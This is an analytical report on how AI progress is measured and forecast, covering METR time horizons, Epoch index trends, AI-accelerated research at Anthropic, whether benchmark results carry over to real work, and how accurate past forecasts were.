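
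Later measurements have ruled out the single S-curve. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, so a bend in June implies a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, or 7 without METR's public tasks. The November 2026 estimate of 27 hours comes from a newer set of tasks, but even if correcting errors in the human times reduced it to 12 hours, it would be more than twice the ceiling.

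The two-wave model can be checked against only a few months of data, and so far it has predicted badly. It predicted a slowdown in the second half of 2026, but METR's November update reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons far above the original exponential. Ge and colleagues had presented their curves as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. Their point about breakthroughs still holds even though the predicted timing was wrong, because an exponential made of successive waves needs another wave to continue.

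### The change of pace in 2024

General capability indices show an earlier break in the trend. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. To check that the pattern was not due to chance, Epoch AI fitted several types of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. On three of the four measures, progress had clearly accelerated relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards.

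Reasoning models are the most likely explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The break in the index comes five months before the first reasoning model, but a fit that joins two straight lines would place it too early if those models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth. The method is also imprecise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time in artificial data that had none.

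In early 2026, some forecasters argued that the faster pace would not last. Reinforcement learning had started with a tiny share of training compute, so developers could expand it quickly without adding much to the total. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, expanding reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, and another tenfold expansion raises it to 200. A third raises it to 1,100, which is more than a year's growth at the usual rate of fivefold a year. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. These forecasters expected progress to begin slowing in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time that year or the next.

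No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. Gemini 3 Pro led the Epoch index with 154 points in November 2025, and a gain of 14 points would have taken the best score to 168 a year later. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The argument may still prove right in 2027. The gains from reinforcement learning may also have slowed while something else made up the difference.

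### When AI speeds up AI research

One candidate is AI itself. AI agents write code and run experiments at the companies that develop them, so a better model can speed up work on its successor. Cunningham and colleagues analyse this feedback with a growth model from the economics of innovation. A simplified version is

dA/dt = R × A^ε.

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute. R is inputs from outside the loop, such as human researchers and chips. The exponent ε is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when A rises by 1%. It reflects both that earlier discoveries can make new ones harder or easier to find and that better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research.

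Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of R × A^(ε−1). If R stays fixed, every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(ε−1). The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes 12.

| ε | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

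If ε is below 1, progress dwindles unless the outside inputs grow. If it is above 1, progress accelerates even when they don't, and at 1.2 the equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. Some physical limit would stop the acceleration long before then.

In practice companies keep hiring and buying chips, so R grows. If it grows at a steady rate n and ε is below 1, the growth rate of A eventually settles at n/(1 − ε). Feedback that raises ε from 0 to 0.5 doubles this long-run rate, so a doubling in the pace of progress does not show that ε has passed 1.

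Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated which side of the threshold AI is on. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year, which in their model means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch index. For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, those 4.5 points must in turn roughly double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues consider the figure very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing.

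### METR's assessment at Anthropic

Outsiders rarely see the data that would settle such questions. From August to October 2026, a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where it interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period already included most of the speed-up from reasoning models. The main figures, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists them, are:

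| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower result across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased internal models do not fit this pattern.

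METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that estimate implies it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

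Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, the company's stated reason was to protect confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. Outsiders can therefore examine the case for a doubled pace on benchmarks, but not the reasoning behind the 80%. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks and are increasingly saturated.

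The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

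Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If algorithms and compute normally each account for half of progress, doubling the total without faster growth in compute requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that it matters as much as labour, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. Because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, Cotra raises the figure to about ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

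The agreement between ten and twelve is weak evidence, since the calculation depends heavily on the assumed exponent on labour. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers would need to work 3.7 times as fast if the exponent is 0.7, and 21 times as fast if it is 0.3.

The staff reports can also update the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. The reported speedup rose from fourfold in April to twelvefold in November, while the index gained 14 to 20 points a year. The speedup therefore grew by about 10% to 14% per index point, just short of the 15% threshold. But self-reports tend to be too high, and faster staff do not shorten the parts of research spent waiting for computers.

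### Bottlenecks in compute and experiments

The square root in Cotra's calculation is a mild bottleneck, because progress can still rise without limit if labour does. A stricter bottleneck would eventually stop the acceleration. Suppose every experiment takes one day of a researcher's work and one day of computer time, and neither can replace the other. If AI makes the researcher ten times as fast, the experiment takes 1.1 days instead of 2, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast researcher could only double the pace, and the company would need more chips to go faster.

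Experiments already use most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. It is much less clear whether researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing better experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

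AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% as much compute as before, a 1.8-fold improvement, and further gains in the same process can never make the improvement twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as making existing code run faster, and least with new model designs, which need expensive training runs to test. Local opposition could also restrict compute. In the United States, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

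Other economists think such limits would delay an acceleration but not prevent it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra income pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough, so the disagreement is partly about whether AI can take over the remaining tasks before they slow down the rest.

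In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill found none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team at Anthropic saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the team's analysis of bottlenecks is redacted. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company experiment by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

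## Whether test results carry over to untested work

Nearly all measurements of progress so far come from tests with clear instructions and fixed scoring. Much paid work has neither. A test score is a guide to such work only if the test has construct validity, meaning it measures the ability its designers claim to measure, and the result transfers, meaning it carries over to tasks or settings outside the test.

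### Rival explanations of a high score

A model that does well on a test of legal questions may be able to reason about law in general. But it may only be good at answering questions when the tester supplies the relevant text, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three explanations fit the same scores, but they lead to different predictions about how well the model would handle a request that requires a search for current cases. More questions of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) traces this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations can fit incompatible generalisations.

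Theory gives little help in judging whether test results carry over to untested work. Physicists apply the same law of gravity to a falling stone and to the Moon, but according to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), the regularities researchers have found in neural networks typically hold only within closely related settings.

A model can do well on a test without being as good at the work the test is meant to represent, for several reasons. The training text may contain the test. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and can solve half of the others, it scores 60%, ten points more than it would have scored without memorising any. Multiple-choice questions may also help the model by including the right answer among the options. Programming tests often give clear feedback, because the code either runs or fails. Short tasks leave little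 time for early mistakes to cause later ones, and most tests involve no colleagues or clients who change their minds. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work for reasons like these.

In their original study of time horizons, Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how AI performance changes as tasks get messier. They listed 16 features that make work messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many applied to each of METR's longer tasks. The average was 3.2, and no task had more than 8. In the largest collection of tasks, each extra feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, after accounting for task length. Writing a good research paper has between 9 and 15 of the features. If the trend continued from 3.2 features to 12, the middle of that range, the success rate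 would fall by 71 points, which is impossible for a model that starts at 50%. The trend must therefore flatten somewhere, but METR had no tasks messy enough to show where. However, AI improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks.

The choice of tasks can also exaggerate progress. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. Such benchmarks contain too little of the work that will stay out of AI's reach for longer.

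Even a sensible-looking measure can rank models wrongly. Reynolds cites a study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. The answers showed the expected pattern. For example, higher sexism scores went with higher racism scores. But the questionnaires ranked the models differently from their behaviour on matched tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

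In a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. These weaknesses lead to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap" between AI's performance on tests and in practice. Few public findings could be used to measure this gap. Of the 71 quantitative findings about AI progress that Costa collected, 62 were benchmark results and only four were field experiments, which test AI under real conditions. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71, so one peculiarity of its tasks could distort most of the record.

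### Two sound studies that do not join

Predictions about real work usually combine several studies, such as one of a model's test scores and another of how well people correct its mistakes. Reynolds argues that two well-supported steps do not automatically make a well-supported chain. In the paper's notation, where Warr(C) means that the evidence is good enough to accept inference C,

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

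with C₂ ∘ C₁ standing for the first inference followed by the second. Test designers have long said that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds's point is that someone must first check whether the links form a chain at all.

To check whether results carry over, Reynolds describes the end of one study and the start of the next by the same five features: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. All five must match, or separate evidence must show that the difference doesn't matter. In one of the paper's invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal test questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that searches a database. Both figures are true, but the first study didn't test the search and the second didn't count omissions. So if the application overlooks a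 decisive case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations they can see, a fifth of the final memos will still be wrong.

A chain can fail even when all five features match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the quality of the memo after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B),

where the sum runs over the possible states d of the draft. One study may show how drafts depend on the benchmark score, and another how final memos depend on drafts. The formula needs something more, which is how review works for drafts from a system with that particular score. The two studies are enough only if the score makes no difference to review once the state of the draft is known.

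Suppose a weak AI system mostly makes up citations, which reviewers notice, while a strong one mostly leaves out important cases, which they often miss. In a test with equal numbers of drafts from each, reviewers catch 86% of the defects (an invented figure). That rate could badly overstate the share they would catch in new drafts from the strong system alone.

| | Defective drafts | Defects that reviewers catch | Defective memos, using the average catch rate | Defective memos in fact |
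|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 30% | 95% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Strong system | 10% | 60% | 1.4% | 4.0% |

The combined prediction puts the two systems in the wrong order, although both studies measured what they set out to measure.

### From a test score to a client

Reynolds works through a longer example, again with invented results. A law firm in Ontario is considering a product built on a model that scored high on legal reasoning. The product searches the firm's database and drafts a one-page memo, which a lawyer reviews line by line. The firm wants to use it for two kinds of request: whether a dismissal clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should get.

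The benchmark cannot settle this, because its questions came with the relevant materials and nobody reviewed the answers. The firm therefore tests the whole procedure on 400 requests from its own files. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the cases that each memo must cite. The firm will accept a use only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos have a serious defect, and if no memo cites a source that cannot be found. The firm also repeats the test with irrelevant cases placed near the top of the search results.

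| Request | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Dismissal clause, with irrelevant cases | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Notice period | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Rejected |
| Notice period, with irrelevant cases | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Rejected |

The second row has only one more defective final memo than the first, but this raises the upper limit on the defect rate from 2.35% to 3.11%. The catch rates differ much more. If review introduced no new defects, lawyers removed 97% of the defects from memos on dismissal clauses but only 65% from those on notice periods. The catch rate for one kind of request would have been a poor guide to the other, even though both belong to employment law.

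The local test does not show that the benchmark predicts anything, because the firm tried only one product. That product's benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests, so it cannot explain why some memos failed. To test the benchmark, the firm would have to try several products and see whether those with higher scores produced fewer defects. The firm does not need to do this for its own decision, because it now has direct evidence of how the product performs and no longer has to infer this from the score.

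The client's outcome depends on more than whether a memo is defective. Someone may notice a mistake before acting on it, or a correct memo may arrive too late to be useful. Reynolds argues that a claim about consequences for clients is not ready for testing if nobody can observe whether defects reach clients. The firm must also compare its options, including using the product less or not at all, and decide how many defects it would accept to save an hour of a lawyer's time.

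Companies have made this kind of inference. Reynolds describes how legal-research vendors advertised their products as free of hallucinations (made-up content) because the products searched reliable databases. Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that both companies' tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The databases may well have been reliable, but the vendors had given no evidence about how the products used them.

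### Work that people judge as a whole

In programming, researchers can score the same code by automatic tests and by human judgement, then compare the results directly. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this for 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's reviewers asked whether each project could adopt an agent's code without substantial extra work. The code often did its main job correctly but was not usable as it stood because it lacked adequate tests or documentation or did not meet the project's standards. The sample was small, and the agents dated from early 2025.

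In a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, METR (2026) asked open-source maintainers to review code that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, and they would have rejected much of it. METR didn't show them code that had failed the tests, and assumed they would reject all of it. If the tests wrongly failed some good code, this assumption makes the maintainers look stricter than they are, but the benchmark's creators had screened the tests for that fault.

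The gap also appears outside programming. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, consists of well-defined assignments, and experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects, and reviewers decide whether a client would accept the result. In autumn 2025, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as the professional's on 47.6% of GDPval tasks, while the best agent completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects acceptably. Models have improved greatly since, so neither figure describes current systems. But both figures come from the same generation of models, and using the GDPval result to predict the Remote Labor Index result would have overestimated it by a factor of 19.

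METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to a Newsroom America report on an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. However, METR also rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The two findings are consistent if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. Together they show fast improvement from a low level, which would not show up in a count of useful designs.

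METR makes the same distinction between kinds of work in its separate assessments of new models. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial advance over Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check. But METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain about this.

### Agents on OpenAI's own research tasks

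OpenAI has compared agents with the work its researchers need done. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company describes how it uses coding agents in its research, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often they finished a task without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
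| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula converts these rates into a rough time horizon. If typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. METR's figure for the best public models is up to 27 hours, twelve times the October horizon. Naam calculates a larger gap at 80% success. He infers the models' benchmark horizons from their Epoch index scores, and finds them 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

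Much of the twelvefold gap may come from differences in how well the people being timed know the code. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on problems from METR's own code. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer 1.5 to 5.4 hours, which is consistent with OpenAI's 2.2 hours. If OpenAI based its estimates on its own experienced staff, the two results may be compatible. A manager planning work for those staff would still need the shorter figure.

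Growth was slower inside OpenAI, and the difference in timing does not explain why. An increase from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months is one doubling every five months, compared with one every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. Naam also finds that the gap widened from June to October. But a trend based on two dates is unreliable, and researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

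Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A task's length is therefore not enough to predict whether an agent will complete it.

### From benchmark problems to open problems in mathematics

The best evidence for transfer comes from mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult original problems with answers, such as numbers, that a program can check. Models solved under 2% of them when the benchmark appeared in November 2024, but later came close to saturating it. In late 2026, AI proved some of the most famous open conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's model Claude in November. High benchmark scores alone had left reasonable doubt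 about research, where mathematicians must build a proof without knowing whether one exists.

A list of famous successes does not give a success rate, because it leaves out the failures. For OpenAI's October 2026 results, the number of problems attempted is known. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), counted solutions or progress on 372 of them (about 9%). OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of a sign error.

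A score of 9% on research problems is remarkable and shows that models had learned to do more than produce short answers to exam questions, but it is far below a nearly perfect benchmark score. The forecaster who expected benchmark skill to carry over was right that some of it would, but could not have calculated the 9% from results on FrontierMath, whose problems all had known answers.

The object tested, one of Reynolds's five features, differed between the benchmark and the research. A benchmark run tests a model alone, but Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis for part of the work. Success after a high score also doesn't establish that the score predicts success. To establish that, researchers would have to give the same open problems to several models and see whether those with higher FrontierMath scores solved more.

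### Cheap checking as an explanation

Test results carry over well in mathematics but poorly to the design of evaluations. A popular explanation is that AI does best where answers are easy to check. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has said much the same about software, adding that the tasks must not need many new ideas. Easy checking could help in training, because reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable signal of which attempts succeeded. It could also help in use, because a checker can pick out one good answer from many bad ones. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%, but without a checker the user has no easy way to tell which answers are right.

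Trends in test scores fit this explanation. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can verify answers automatically and have deliberately trained their models. But because developers train most on fields with checkable answers, models might do well in them because of the extra training, regardless of how easy the answers are to check.

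Models can do badly at tasks that are easy to check if they cannot see or handle what they are working on. Time horizons are far shorter for visual computer use than for software, although it is often easy to check whether a form has been filled in correctly. METR's note on limits attributes the gap partly to poor perception. It also puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes, although the result is easy to check.

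OpenAI's figures also fit poorly with the explanation based on checking. Code that runs models for users can be tested, yet agents finished that work much less often than they monitored training runs. The monitoring may be more routine. If so, difficulty matters more than checking in this case, and the explanation has to account for that.

If ease of checking strongly affects what AI can do, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results in mathematics. A counterexample, which disproves a conjecture with a single case, is often easier to check than a long proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, examined the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on them, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against a strong effect, although software that checks formal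 proofs also makes long arguments easy to verify.

A weaker version of the explanation remains plausible, in which easy checking helps but perception, difficulty and training also matter. This version could fit any result unless independent raters scored how easy each task was to check before anyone ran the models. Researchers could then compare easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks that take people equally long and that developers have trained on equally little. If models did no better on the easy-to-check tasks, the explanation would be wrong. It would also count against the explanation if models trained heavily in a field with good automatic checks did not improve outside that field's benchmarks.

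Equally fast progress on work that is hard to check would also count against this explanation. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found signs of exponential growth in several fields, at very different levels, but it used existing benchmarks, which already have scoring rules. The judgement tasks are a better test. The advance on evaluation design within a year is an early result that the explanation did not predict. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

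## How accurate forecasts have been, for benchmarks and for real-world outcomes

Forecasters have been making numerical predictions about AI progress, with dates, for several years, so researchers can now compare many of them with what happened. People who follow AI closely have predicted the next year's benchmark scores fairly well, while most other groups have underestimated progress. Predictions about money, public opinion and politics have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

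### Medians, intervals and scores

In forecasting surveys, people predict an event, such as an AI system winning a medal by a certain date, by giving a probability. They predict a quantity, such as a benchmark score, by giving a median, which is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Many also give a range that they think has a stated chance, often 80%, of containing the outcome.

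The method is more complicated for dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks researchers for three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves into one. Both steps require judgement, and the combined median may be a year that no respondent gave.

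An accurate median can come with a bad interval. Suppose one forecaster predicts a score of 60%, with an 80% interval from 58% to 62%, and another predicts 50%, with an 80% interval from 20% to 80%. If the model scores 65%, the first forecaster's median was closer but the interval was too narrow, while the second's median was off by 15 points but the interval contained the score. Comparing how good their intervals are takes many questions, because even well-calibrated 80% intervals should miss the outcome about one time in five.

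If an event happens, the Brier penalty for having forecast it with probability p is (1 − p)². The logarithmic penalty, which uses the same formula as training loss, is −ln p. Lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% raises the Brier penalty only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the outcomes. The last column of the table gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

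| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
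| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The respondents were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Seventy-three percent reported academic or professional experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

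Their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards, so the errors largely cancelled in the combined median. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3 had beaten the earlier group's end-of-2025 forecast before 2025 began.

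The largest error on a benchmark was for Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would invite scrutiny. The comparison on OSWorld is doubtful because the benchmark's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year the real figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the shortfall, and the rest arose because revenue grew almost five times in one year. Public concern, by contrast, rose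 much less than respondents expected. Some had thought job losses and safety worries would make AI a major public issue.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the danger ratings of its own models. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier penalty was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill. The 30% forecast was the furthest off. Many respondents argued that models would not invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's high rating also applied to a model that gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, which respondents had not expected.

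A more accurate median did not always come with more reliable intervals. The median for FrontierMath was off by less than a point, yet almost a quarter of the intervals missed the outcome, while the median for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high and only 13% of the intervals missed. Across the seven questions, about 77% of intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because everyone was forecasting the same seven outcomes and one exceptional year for revenue made many intervals miss together.

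### Superforecasters and expert panels

Groups with less confidence in rapid progress did worse on capabilities. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later happened:

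| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

For the olympiad question, the Brier penalties are similar, at 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists. The logarithmic penalties differ more, at 3.8 and 2.5, because the superforecasters were much more confident that the event would not happen.

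There is good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI, but their misses on these four results are closer to one large error than four separate ones. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would miss on every one. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. With such strong links between them, the chance could be as high as 2.3%.

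They were not poor forecasters in general. Over all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, predicting, for example, that direct air capture would remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, when it removed 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the existing trend would continue. These rules did well because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, but forecasting habits that work on such questions lead to errors when a technology is moving fast.

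The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them, so the jump in ability was probably smaller than the scores suggest.

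Forecasts for FrontierMath were more clearly wrong. In forecasts cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts gave even odds of a score of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizons suggests that some of these errors came from relying on an older, slower trend. In spring 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies one doubling every seven months, almost exactly METR's original trend, although growth had been faster for well over a year. A four-month doubling time would have given more than six hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

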